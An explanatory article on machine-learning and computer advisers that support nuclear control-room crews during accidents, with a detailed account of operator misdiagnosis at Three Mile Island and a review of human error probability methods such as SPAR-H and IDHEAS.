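# Machine learning as an adviser to reactor operators during accidents

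## What operators do in a reactor accident and what a computer adviser could add

A computer adviser helps the crew in a nuclear power plant's control room, meaning the licensed operators and the shift supervisor, during an accident. It reads the plant's instruments and displays a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended step, but the crew takes any action. Much of the literature calls these advisers operator support systems. Engineers have built them since the early 1980s. The first ones ran on rules that specialists wrote by hand. Later ones use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to example data, mostly from simulated accidents.

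How much they can help depends on what the crew has to do, and that begins with the physics of the fuel.

### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction that splits uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. For uranium fuel that has run at steady power for two years, *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2011) puts it at about 6.5% of operating power right after shutdown and a tenth of that eight hours later. Published figures for one day after shutdown range from about 0.4% to 1%, and the higher figure is a round number from Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*.

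The core of a large plant produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so decay heat starts near 195 megawatts and is still 12 to 30 megawatts the next day. Even 12 megawatts boils away about five kilograms of water a second at atmospheric pressure. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel dries out and heats up. Above roughly 1,000°C, the metal tubes that hold the fuel can balloon, burst and react with the surrounding steam. Engineers call it a severe accident when the core is badly damaged or melts. An uncooled core can reach that point in days or hours, and a broken pipe shortens the time.

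### Two standard accidents

Most power reactors are pressurised water reactors. In these, water under high pressure circulates in a closed loop between the core and several steam generators, which are large heat exchangers. The hot water runs through thousands of thin tubes, and separate water outside them boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the loop at pressure, and operators normally use the water level in that tank to judge how much water the loop holds.

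The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its glossary entry *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)*, defines a loss-of-coolant accident as one in which water escapes from the loop faster than the normal makeup system can replace it. The leak can be any size up to a complete break of the largest pipe. A break that large is obvious at once. Small leaks are harder for a crew. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that they may show very little until they reach a critical threshold. A small leak is usually simple to deal with if the crew notices it early.

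In a steam generator tube rupture, one of the thin tubes breaks and radioactive water from the core side pours into the steam side. The steam lines lead out of the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor, and their safety valves release steam into the open air. So the plant loses water it cannot recover, and radioactivity may get outside. The crew has to work out which steam generator has the leak, close it off, cool the reactor through the others, and lower the pressure in the core-side loop until water stops flowing through the break.

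A pipe break inside the containment and a steam generator tube rupture can look much alike at first, because pressure and water level in the loop fall in both. Operators tell them apart by where the water goes. After a pipe break, pressure, humidity and radiation rise in the containment. After a tube rupture, radiation rises in a steam line and the water level climbs in one steam generator. The two accidents require quite different responses, and a crew that mistakes a tube rupture for a pipe break may not close off the damaged steam generator.

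### The crew and its tools

A control-room crew is small. Typically, two or more operators work at the panels while a supervisor directs them and reads out the procedure, often with a shift manager or safety engineer standing by. More help arrives later, but this crew makes the first decisions.

Automatic systems act before operators do. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, according to the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014). The main steam valves closed after the plant lost outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute of that loss, all without a decision by the operators. Emergency cooling pumps also start automatically, and in boiling water reactors, one of the two common types, the NRC describes pumps that can run on steam from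 the core if outside power fails. The decisions left to operators mostly come afterwards: whether the automatic response has worked, when to stop it, and what to do about a failure that no automatic system covers.

The crew gets its information from instruments and alarms. An alarm shows that a reading has crossed a limit, but not why, and a serious disturbance sets off many alarms at nearly the same time.

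The crew follows written procedures. Abnormal operating procedures cover disturbances that have not yet shut the reactor down, and emergency operating procedures take over after an emergency shutdown. Choosing among them takes judgement. Cho and Lee (2026) observe in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that in large pressurised water reactors, the number and complexity of the abnormal procedures alone make the choice difficult under time pressure. Training has traditionally concentrated on mastering the procedures. In a study for the NRC, Mumaw, Swatzier and colleagues argued that operators also need skill in assessing a situation and planning, for cases where no procedure exists or the procedure is less prescriptive.

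### Four mental activities, and how each goes wrong

In 2000 the NRC published a revised version of ATHEANA, a method for finding the conditions under which a competent crew does something unsafe. Its premise is that operators seldom err at random. Instead, circumstances mislead them about the plant's state, and they take an action that seems correct to them. The method divides the crew's mental work into four activities: detecting, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. A later NRC framework adds teamwork as a fifth, but the four remain in use, and Cho and Lee designed their adviser around them.

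Detecting means picking out the readings that matter from more than anyone can watch. Operators notice some readings because an alarm flashes or a value changes fast. They have to look for others, and where they look depends on what they already think is happening. The typical error is to miss an indication. In a tube rupture, for example, they might miss the radiation reading on one steam line among the alarms that came with the shutdown.

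To assess the situation, operators try to explain the readings. They build what NRC researchers call a situation model, an account of the plant's present state, and use it to predict what should happen next. The crew's situation awareness is how well that model fits the real plant, now and in the near future. Operators then check each new reading against the model. They usually stop looking for an explanation if they decide that the model already explains the reading, that the instrument is probably faulty, or that the value is normal for the present conditions.

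Operators form an account of what has gone wrong and interpret readings in light of it, which is efficient most of the time. The typical error is to misinterpret a true reading so that it fits the account. ATHEANA uses the term "fixation error" for a failure to revise the account as contrary evidence arrives. Accidents that look simple at first are the worst in this respect. Strong early evidence points to a familiar fault, the crew acts sensibly on it, and by the time contrary readings arrive, the crew has reasons to discount them.

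Operators follow written procedures in an accident, but they still do much of the planning themselves. According to the NRC, they set the goals, select the procedure, judge whether its steps will achieve those goals, and adapt it if they will not. The typical planning error is to follow the wrong plan, often because the crew has misjudged the state of the plant. A crew that understands the plant's state may also delay a step because of its drawbacks, such as a release of radiation or a long clean-up. With safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into the loop, the crew has to weigh one safety goal against another. The loop needs the water in certain accidents, but the pumps will overfill the pressurizer if they run too long, so the crew must decide when to stop them. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew cut the flow back while the reactor was still losing water.

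Operators carry out the plan by moving switches and valves. At this stage, an operator can intend the right action but do something else, or nothing. They may forget a step that the procedure allows "as time permits", or close the valve on the wrong steam generator out of habit. Such errors can go uncorrected for a while, because a nuclear plant responds slowly compared with an aircraft, and operators see its processes only through instruments. For the same reasons, the NRC suggests that predicting the plant's behaviour can matter more to good control than watching for feedback.

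### What an adviser could offer

Each of these errors suggests a kind of help, and Cho and Lee pair them off in just this way.

An adviser can offer validated signals to guard against missed or misleading readings. It compares a sensor's reading with those of its duplicates, or with the value that other instruments imply, and flags any reading that is out of line. Operators are then less likely to be misled by a faulty reading, or to dismiss a surprising one as a fault if it has passed the check.

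A computer adviser can offer a diagnosis to counter a wrong assessment. Cho and Lee's screen shows the most likely condition and the number of the matching procedure. If the operator asks, it also lists the other candidates with a confidence level for each, and a plant diagram highlights in colour the systems that contributed most to the result. Cho and Lee chose this over a single diagnosis because the symptoms of different faults overlap. Showing a second candidate may also keep a crew from settling too early on the first. A single wrong diagnosis, presented confidently, could lead the crew to do so, especially because people tend to rely on automated output instead of doing their own checks (automation bias).

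A forecast of the time remaining helps a crew plan. Cho and Lee's module displays the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). In an accident after shutdown, the comparable figure would be the time until the water no longer covers the core, or until a tank runs dry. Ordinary instruments don't show these times. If a crew knows it has forty minutes rather than five, it can verify a diagnosis before acting on it.

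An adviser can also recommend a procedure, a step within it, or another way of restoring a lost function. This is the most direct help it can give and probably the riskiest, because a crew can accept a recommendation without assessing the situation for itself.

Finally, the adviser checks the action taken. It compares what the operator did with what the procedure requires, or the plant's response with the expected one, and displays any mismatch. This should catch errors such as forgetting a step or operating the wrong valve, but it will not catch a step performed correctly from the wrong procedure unless the adviser has made its own diagnosis.

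These are reasons to expect a computer adviser to help, but they fall short of evidence that it does. Cho and Lee had not yet tried their screen with operators when they described it in July 2026.

### Advice, automation and two ways to build an adviser

Automatic control acts directly on the plant. When pressure in the loop falls below a set value, the injection pumps start whether or not anyone understands why it fell. An adviser can affect the reactor only through the crew, so a correct diagnosis has no effect if nobody reads it. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* makes the same distinction, treating support systems as advisory and leaving control to the operators.

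Computer advisers come in two main kinds, both already familiar to the specialists who met in Manchester in 1996 at the invitation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One kind, the expert system, draws its conclusions from rules that specialists have written down, such as "if pressure in the loop is falling and radiation is high in one steam line, suspect a tube rupture in that steam generator." An engineer can read the rule behind an answer, but the rules cover only cases that somebody foresaw. The IAEA's report of the meeting, *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), also warns that the decision tree behind the rules can grow enormously and become hard to maintain.

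A machine-learning predictor has no such list of rules. Engineers fit it to many example accidents until it labels them correctly or forecasts their readings, then apply it to the plant's live data. Its weak point is that it may still produce an answer for an out-of-distribution event, which is one unlike anything in the examples. Cho and Lee list this as a barrier to using such models in plants, along with faulty instruments and the differences between simulated and real plant data.

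### Accuracy and help

Studies of machine-learning diagnosis mostly report how often the model is right on a fixed set of events. That figure alone does not show whether a crew would do better with the model. Suppose a crew working alone would correctly identify 90 accidents out of 100, and an adviser 95. If the adviser's five errors all fall among the ten accidents the crew would also get wrong, the two together can identify at most 95. If the errors fall among the 90 the crew would get right, the result depends on how the crew treats the advice. The crew would identify 100 if it always recognised the better answer, 95 if it always followed the adviser, 90 if it always ignored the adviser, and 85 if it followed the adviser only when the adviser was wrong. These totals do not account for the time the crew spends reading the advice.

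An adviser helps only if crews do better with it than without it. To test this, researchers have to put crews through the same accidents with and without the adviser, preferably in a full-scope simulator, and compare what the crews do. A full-scope simulator is a working replica of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant.

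## Three Mile Island, 1979: how a trained crew misread its reactor

Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2, one of two pressurised water reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power. Four licensed men were on shift: the operators Craig Faust and Edward Frederick, the foreman Fred Scheimann and the supervisor William Zewe. All four had trained in the US Navy's reactor programme. For more than two hours they acted as if the loop that cools the core held too much water, when it was losing water through a valve, and about half the core melted.

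### The first fifteen minutes

At 4:00 a.m. the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped. Workers had spent the night trying to clear a blocked filter, and some water had got into an air line that the pumps' controls depended on. The turbine shut down. With little to carry its heat away, the water in the core loop expanded and the pressure rose. At about 155 bar a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as designed, and released steam into a drain tank in the containment. Eight seconds after the turbine stopped, the reactor shut down automatically.

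The pressure then fell. Within fifteen seconds of the turbine stopping, the control system cut power to the relief valve to close it, but the valve stuck open. The valve's lamp on the panel still went out, because it was wired to the valve's electrical supply and showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. The crew took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed.

Meanwhile three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running. He did not see that a valve was closed in each of the two lines to the steam generators. The valves may have been closed since a test two days before, and a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for one of them. The crew found the closed valves at about 4:08 and opened them. The delay probably made little difference to the core, but it distracted the crew during the most important minutes.

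At about 4:02, with the pressure dropping fast, the safety injection pumps started forcing nearly 4,000 litres of water a minute into the loop. That was the right response to a leak. But the level in the pressuriser was climbing, and at about 4:05 Frederick shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 400 litres a minute. The loop lost about 120,000 litres before anyone closed off the leak, an average of about 860 litres a minute, so from 4:05 the crew was replacing less than half of the water being lost.

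The level rose because the hole was at the top of the pressuriser. Steam escaped through it, the pressure there fell, and water from the rest of the loop surged up into the tank. As the pressure dropped further, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser, so the tank filled even though the loop was emptying.

### Why the crew's reading made sense

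Operators learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, a condition they call "going solid". A cushion of steam at the top of the tank normally absorbs changes in the volume of the water. Without this cushion, slight warming or a little extra water can raise the pressure sharply, perhaps enough to damage the loop. Frederick later testified that the fast-rising level convinced him that the pumps were adding too much water and that the system would soon be solid.

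The readings also did not look like a loss-of-coolant accident as the crew knew it. The plant's procedures described an accident in which pressure and pressuriser level both fall, and did not cover a case where the two moved in opposite directions. The crew had not practised such a case either. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate the accident found that the training simulator, run by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure.

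The crew had a level gauge that showed plenty of water, a lamp that seemed to show a closed valve, and a procedure whose description of a leak did not match what they saw. Only the low pressure did not fit, and nobody found a good explanation for it. The level gauge was working properly, and nothing in the crew's training would have made them distrust what they inferred from it.

### Two hours of contrary signs

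The strongest clue was the temperature of the pipe between the relief valve and the drain tank. Under one of the plant's procedures, 93°C (200°F) indicated that the valve was open. Zewe asked for the reading and remembered it as about 110°C, though the recorded data show that it reached 141°C. He had reason to discount it because a valve on that line had been leaking for some time, so the pipe usually ran hot. He also believed that the relief valve had opened only briefly that morning, and he expected the pipe to take a while to cool.

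At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment. At 4:15 the overfilled drain tank burst its safety disc, and radioactive water poured into the building. The gauges for that tank were behind the main panel, where the operators could not see them. Temperature and pressure in the containment rose, and at about 5:30 the crew closed off one steam generator because they suspected it was leaking steam.

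Readings from the neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel also began to climb, because steam had replaced water that had been blocking neutrons. A sample from the loop seemed to show too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, so the crew worried that the chain reaction might be restarting and added more boron.

Soon after 5:00 the four pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew shut them down to prevent damage, the last two at about 5:40, and expected the water to keep circulating by itself as hot water rose and cooler water sank. Steam in the pipes prevented that. Shortly after 6:00 the top of the core was no longer under water.

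This is the fixation error that ATHEANA describes, and the crew did not have to be very careless to make it. They noticed most of these signs and had a plausible explanation for each: a leaky valve, a faulty steam generator, weak boron, pumps in trouble. Together these explanations required several unrelated faults, while one open valve would have accounted for everything. But the signs appeared at intervals over two hours, on different panels, and the crew was still busy with one when the next appeared. By then they had also cut off water to the core because they believed the loop was too full, so accepting that there was a leak would have meant accepting that the core had needed that water.

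Brian Mehler, a supervisor arriving for the next shift, had not been working on the problem. He thought the pipe temperature was too high, and at about 6:20 the crew closed the block valve, a backup in the same line. Accounts differ on how much this was based on a diagnosis rather than just trying a remaining option. The pressure began to rise immediately, but the loop had already lost more than a third of its water.

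Even so, the crew did not promptly turn the injection pumps back up. A newcomer had corrected their mistaken belief about the valve, but they still did not realize how much water was gone, which was the more dangerous error. Much of the damage to the core came after the valve was shut.

### What the inquiries blamed

In its August 1979 report, the NRC's inspection office put the most weight on operator error. It concluded that the plant's equipment and procedures would have prevented serious damage if the crew had let the emergency cooling run. That conclusion is correct, and later inquiries accepted it, but it does not explain why four qualified men, and the managers and engineers who joined them during the morning, all missed the same thing.

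The president's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that October. It agreed that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but traced them to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a regulator too preoccupied with equipment. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by Mitchell Rogovin, reached much the same view in January 1980. The Essex Corporation, which studied the control room for Rogovin, denied that the operators themselves were deficient. In a December 1979 paper on human factors in the accident, the NRC (1979) quoted Essex's remark that power plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age". The paper also linked what the operators did and failed to do to the plant's engineering and design, and to their training, experience and emergency procedures.

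More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Faust told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Stress and haste raise error rates, and they may well have helped to keep the crew from noticing the closed feedwater valves. They explain the cut in injection less well, because Frederick had a reason for the cut that his training would have given him on a quiet day too, and the crew kept misreading the reactor for nearly two hours after the first rush of alarms.

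The displays explain more, since a lamp connected to the valve itself would probably have let the crew end the accident within minutes. But they do not explain why the crew trusted the pressuriser level. That gauge was accurate, and the crew misinterpreted the reading.

The best evidence on this point is that operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the fuel was not damaged because the reactor had been at only 9% power. Since crews at two plants made the same mistake, the fault is more likely to lie in what the industry taught them than in the individuals.

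At least one engineer had recognized this problem. In February 1978, Bert Dunn of Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to tell operators not to reduce injection until they were sure the water in the loop was safely below its boiling point. The company had still not sent the instruction when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later. The NRC also knew about the Davis-Besse event but did not pass on a warning to other crews.

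The sociologist Charles Perrow made Three Mile Island a leading example in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he argued that in systems as complex and tightly connected as a reactor, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody can anticipate, and that blaming operators afterwards misses the point. In 2001 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied that this accident had been anticipated, and that the failure to act on the warning was an ordinary failure of management. Dunn's memo supports Hopkins's view, because it identified both the error and the remedy. Perrow is still persuasive on how the accident looked from the control room, where nobody had seen the memo.

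On balance, training and the unsent warning best explain the crew's decision at 4:05. The lamp and the scattered gauges explain why the crew didn't shut off the leak until 6:20.

### The inference nobody drew

The crew would have saved the core if they had concluded that the water in the loop was boiling. Boiling meant that steam was taking up room in the loop, so the pressuriser level no longer showed how much water there was. The crew would then have had reason to leave the injection pumps at full flow, even without knowing where the leak was. Finding the open valve early would also have been enough, but it would have solved only this one leak, while the reasoning about boiling applies wherever the leak is.

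Working out how close a reactor's cooling water is to boiling takes its pressure, its temperature and a standard table. Water at 304°C boils once the pressure falls below about 91 bar, and the loop had reached roughly those conditions by 4:06. The operators had both readings on their panels. A computer with the same two signals could have looked up the boiling point every few seconds and displayed the remaining margin as a single number.

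To find the leak as well, the computer would have needed the temperature of the relief valve's outlet pipe, the pressure and level in the drain tank, and the time of the command to close the valve. If the drain tank is still filling a minute after that command and the loop is still losing pressure, the relief valve is the most likely leak. A position sensor on the valve would have made this inference unnecessary.

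Unit 2 had a computer, but it mainly logged readings and printed alarms, and did not combine them into a diagnosis. Thermometers above the core measured the temperature of the fluid leaving it, but the computer made matters worse by printing question marks for any value above 371°C (700°F). Later that morning technicians took the readings by hand and got some above 1,100°C. Others were far lower, and supervisors decided the whole set was unreliable.

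That episode suggests that a better computer might not have changed the outcome. People with the authority to act received the true temperatures and did not believe them. The crew would have had to weigh a message at 4:06 that the loop was boiling against the level gauge, the dark lamp and years of training, and whether they would have turned the pumps back up is guesswork. Dunn's proposed instruction might have made the difference, because it would have told them to leave the pumps on if the water was near boiling.

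### From the accident to the safety parameter display

Some remedies were simple. The NRC told plants to install indicators that directly showed whether relief valves were open, and a meter showing how far the water in the loop was from boiling. It also required an engineer on each shift, the shift technical advisor, who could stand back from the panels and assess the accident, much as Mehler had done by chance. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms without first identifying the accident.

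The main computer requirement was the safety parameter display system, a screen that gathers the most important readings in one place. NRC rules issued in 1982 require it to cover control of the chain reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the cooling loop, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes it as a detection aid that gives operators an integrated overview. At Three Mile Island it would have put readings from separate panels side by side, which could have made the pattern easier to see. But the crew had detected most of the important readings and misinterpreted them, and the display leaves interpretation to the operators.

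Getting even this much into control rooms took years. In 1989 the NRC sent plant owners a letter with a report of its staff's findings. According to the NRC's *Task I.D Control Room Design*, the report described designs the staff had accepted and features it had found unacceptable, with the reasons, but added no new requirements.

The NRC's action plan after the accident also called for research into disturbance analysis, in which a computer works out the cause of an upset from the pattern of readings and alarms. This was closer to the help the crew had lacked at 4:05. Expert systems such as REACTOR soon followed, and the NRC began to fund trials with people. *Experimental applications of an expert system to operator problem solving*, a conference paper that refers to Three Mile Island, reports two of these trials, which tested whether an expert system made reactor operators more effective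 in an emergency.

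## How stress and shortage of time raise error rates

The inquiries into Three Mile Island explained one crew's errors. To judge whether a new display, procedure or adviser is worth installing, a regulator also needs to know how often crews in general would fail at a task, and how much that depends on conditions such as stress and available time. Specialists in human reliability analysis estimate this as a human error probability, the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. A probability of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred attempts. The estimate then goes into a risk assessment of the plant, alongside the chances that pumps and valves fail.

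Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the NRC, quote an estimate that human error is a root cause of 65 to 85% of incidents in commercial nuclear power. That range leaves out the times when crews did the same tasks correctly, so it is not an error probability and cannot show how likely the next crew is to fail. Percentages of errors "due to stress" have the same limitation, and they also depend on what the investigators counted as stress.

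### From a task to a number

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included operators' errors in its estimate of the risk from nuclear plants. For the first minute after a large pipe break, it put the chance that an operator would fail to act correctly at nearly 1. The chance fell to 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours.

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, who had worked on human error since the 1960s, then developed a fuller method with Henry Guttmann. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented the method in draft, and the final edition followed in 1983. An analyst using the handbook breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst raises these probabilities for stress and inexperience,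 lowers them if somebody is likely to catch the error, and combines them into a total for the task.

AERB, India's nuclear regulator, published an example from the Kakrapar plant. In January 2001, an operator switched off the power to a steam generator's level controller without following the procedure. The same supply fed part of the pressure control, where a broken wire had already disabled another part, and the reactor tripped on high pressure. The analysts used probabilities from the handbook's tables: 0.05 for not following the procedure, 0.003 for a check missing from the procedure, and 0.003 for the maintenance check that should have found the broken wire, for a total of 0.056. They made no adjustment for stress or other conditions because the event report had no information on them.

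### Time to diagnose

Diagnosis is harder to break down into steps, so the 1983 edition relates the chance of failure to the time since the first alarms. It gives deliberately cautious figures for screening, so that an analyst can quickly find the errors that matter, and lower figures for detailed work.

| Time since the alarms | Chance of no correct diagnosis, screening | Chance of no correct diagnosis, detailed work |
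|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The usually quoted figure, 0.01 at thirty minutes, is the screening value. Both columns come mainly from specialists' judgement, because few measurements of crews existed when Swain and Guttmann wrote.

Under the 30-minute rule, set out in a 1980 IAEA guide, a plant should be designed not to depend on any action by its operators in the first half hour of an accident. Automatic systems have to handle the accident until then. The rule does not stop operators from acting sooner, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

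That accident also shows a weakness in the table. Even in the screening column, the chance of failure after two hours is below one in a thousand, yet at that point the crew still believed that the loop was too full. One accident cannot disprove a small probability, but the steep fall in the figures over time is realistic only if crews use the time to reconsider, and a crew that has settled on an explanation may not.

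### Stress levels and the military studies behind them

Swain and Guttmann distinguished four levels of stress: very low, optimum, moderately high and extremely high. Errors are fewest at the optimum, because people with too little to do stop paying attention. For an experienced operator following a procedure step by step, moderately high stress doubles the error probability and extremely high stress multiplies it by five. For a novice, the factors are four and ten. For diagnosis under extremely high stress, Swain and Guttmann set the error probability at 0.25, whatever the starting figure.

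The handbook's stress chapter also says that when people try to correct an error under severe time pressure, their error probability doubles with each failed attempt. Someone who starts at 0.25 would have a 0.5 probability of error on the second try and would be certain to fail on the third.

The figures for extreme stress go back to two sets of American military research. In the early 1950s William Ronan collected accounts of in-flight emergencies from Air Force crews. Around 1960 Mitchell Berkun and colleagues staged emergencies for soldiers who did not know they were in an experiment. In one, passengers on a military plane were led to expect a crash landing and had to fill in complicated forms as the plane descended. In another, a soldier alone at an outpost heard shells landing closer and closer and had to repair a radio to call for help.

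These studies still matter because they came closer to producing fear of death than anything researchers could do today. But aircrew and young soldiers differ from licensed operators, and repairing a radio under shellfire has little in common with interpreting pressure gauges. The factor of five is an informed guess about how the results carry over to reactor operators.

### SPAR-H, the simplified successor

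The handbook takes a lot of training and time to use. In the 1990s the Idaho National Laboratory developed a shorter method for the NRC, now called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces where the method's numbers came from.

SPAR-H has only two kinds of task. The base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis, which is the handbook's screening value at thirty minutes, and 0.001 for action, such as operating a switch. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how the crew and plant organise their work. The base probability is multiplied by a factor for each rating.

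Suppose that an average crew needs thirty minutes to diagnose a certain accident, and a real crew has twenty. SPAR-H calls two-thirds of the required time "barely adequate" and assigns a factor of 10. Extreme stress adds a factor of 5, and high complexity another 5. Together they make 250, and 250 times 0.01 is 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

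error probability = (base × combined factor) ÷ (base × (combined factor − 1) + 1)

The corrected probability of failure is 2.5 divided by 3.49, or about 0.72. The correction is the same as multiplying the odds of failure, instead of the probability, by 250. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 250 to 99, so the crew is more likely to fail than to succeed.

If a computer adviser sped up the diagnosis so that twenty minutes was enough, the time factor would drop from 10 to 1. Stress and complexity would still multiply the base by 25, giving an error probability of 0.25. The correction does not apply with only two adverse conditions, but using it anyway for a like-for-like comparison would give 0.20.

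The improvement from 0.72 to 0.25 depends entirely on the assumption that the adviser saves ten minutes, and SPAR-H provides no evidence on whether it does. A crew also needs time to read the advice and decide whether to believe it. If this takes longer than the time the adviser saves, the time factor stays the same or gets worse.

An analyst could instead credit the adviser as a better display. Good displays and controls have a factor of 0.5, while missing or misleading ones have a factor of 50. On these figures, a good adviser would halve the chance of a wrong diagnosis, and a misleading one could raise it from 0.01 to 0.5. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the developers inferred the favourable factors by expert judgement, with no direct link to data, and kept their effect small to avoid giving too much credit.

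SPAR-H also adjusts for one error making another more likely. If a task has an error probability of 0.01 by itself but depends heavily on an earlier task that the crew got wrong, that probability rises to just over 0.5. With low dependence, it rises only to about 0.06. By the same reasoning, a second opinion from an adviser that uses the same faulty sensor as the crew is likely to repeat the crew's mistake.

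### Do the factors multiply?

SPAR-H's developers did not claim to have measured all these effects. Boring and Blackman warn that the conditions may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. Setting the numbers also took considerable judgement. For the complexity factor, for example, the developers used the handbook's figures for responding to several alarms at once and matched "highly complex" to six alarms. In the handbook, the chance of missing a particular alarm keeps rising beyond six alarms and reaches 0.25 when there are more than forty. The crew at Three Mile Island faced far more than forty alarms.

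SPAR-H's developers set the error probability for a diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.05, lower than the handbook's 0.25. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure by arguing that people vary greatly under extreme stress and that there are few data, which is a good reason to doubt both figures.

The most damaging criticism for the worked case is that analysts using SPAR-H may count the same problem twice, as shortage of time and as stress. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, studied how analysts used the method in the petroleum industry. They point out that SPAR-H counts time pressure under stress, though shortage of time usually causes it. In an earlier study by Boring, analysts' ratings of the two conditions for diagnosis had a correlation of 0.67. Double counting may explain part of that correlation,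 but some of it may be real, since hurried crews are often stressed.

If the crew's stress came only from lack of time, the stress factor would no longer apply. The error probability without the adviser would be 0.5 instead of 0.72. With the adviser, only the complexity factor would remain, and the probability would be 0.05 instead of 0.25. The adviser therefore reduces errors about threefold or tenfold, depending on how "stress" is interpreted.

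Laumann and Rasmussen also ask why SPAR-H left out the handbook's value of 0.5 at ten minutes. They suggest a factor of 50 for extreme time pressure, which would raise the first error probability in the worked case from 0.72 to 0.93. The choice of base error rate matters even more. With the handbook's figure for detailed work, 0.001, the original factors would give 0.20. The method is useful for ranking situations, but the worked case cannot be used to estimate how many accidents an adviser would prevent.

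### IDHEAS and the attempt to use more data

The NRC responded to such criticism with a family of methods called IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System). In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, NRC staff members Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra accept that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and write that the resulting uncertainty has sometimes been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They collected error rates from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, and sorted them into 27 tables by the condition involved.

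In one of the experiments, air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft with advice from an automatic system that was right 80% of the time. When they also had a display that made the advice easier to understand, they got 6% of the conflicts wrong, compared with 11% without it. They were also faster (5.4 seconds compared with 7.8) and knew more about the traffic situation. Showing the reasons for advice more clearly can therefore reduce both errors and time, at least in a task that takes a few seconds.

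IDHEAS treats time differently from SPAR-H. It estimates the range of times a crew might need and the time available, then calculates the chance that the crew will need more time than it has. Separately, it estimates the chance that the crew makes a mistake even with enough time. If each chance is 0.1, the total chance of failure is 0.19. This division is helpful for an adviser because faster diagnosis reduces the first chance and more accurate diagnosis reduces the second.

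The version of IDHEAS that analysts use for plant events also adds the effects of most conditions instead of multiplying them. As an illustration, if the SPAR-H factors of 10, 5 and 5 are combined this way, the total is 18 (1 + 9 + 4 + 4) instead of 250. The error probability would then be 0.18 without the adviser and 0.09 with it. The adviser would halve the error probability, a smaller benefit than in either SPAR-H calculation.

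IDHEAS still depends on judgement, because Xing and colleagues include expert estimates among their sources and somebody has to decide whether a result from air traffic control applies to a reactor. Many experiments measure how displays affect people's ability to notice information, but far fewer isolate the decisions people make once they understand the situation. IDHEAS is better supported than SPAR-H, but its support is weakest for the decisions that matter most in an unfamiliar accident.

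### What stress does to a crew

Error factors estimate how much worse people might perform under stress but don't explain how stress affects them. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004) reviewed the psychological research for NASA. One of the better-established effects is that attention narrows. People concentrate on what seems most important or threatening and notice less of everything else. This can help if they are watching the right thing, but otherwise they may miss a decisive reading on another panel or fail to notice an adviser's screen.

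Stress also leaves less room in working memory, which holds information while people use it. An operator can forget an earlier reading or a postponed step. Comparing two explanations of an accident becomes harder, because the operator must keep both in mind along with the readings for and against each. Stress disrupts well-practised actions less. People under pressure tend to fall back on these actions and consider fewer alternatives, which is dangerous when the accident only resembles the one they practised.

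Stress can make team members concentrate on their own jobs and talk less about their joint task. An operator may then see a reading that contradicts the supervisor's diagnosis and not mention it, or mention it once and get no reply. A shared screen could help by showing everyone the reading, but it could also give the crew a reason to talk even less.

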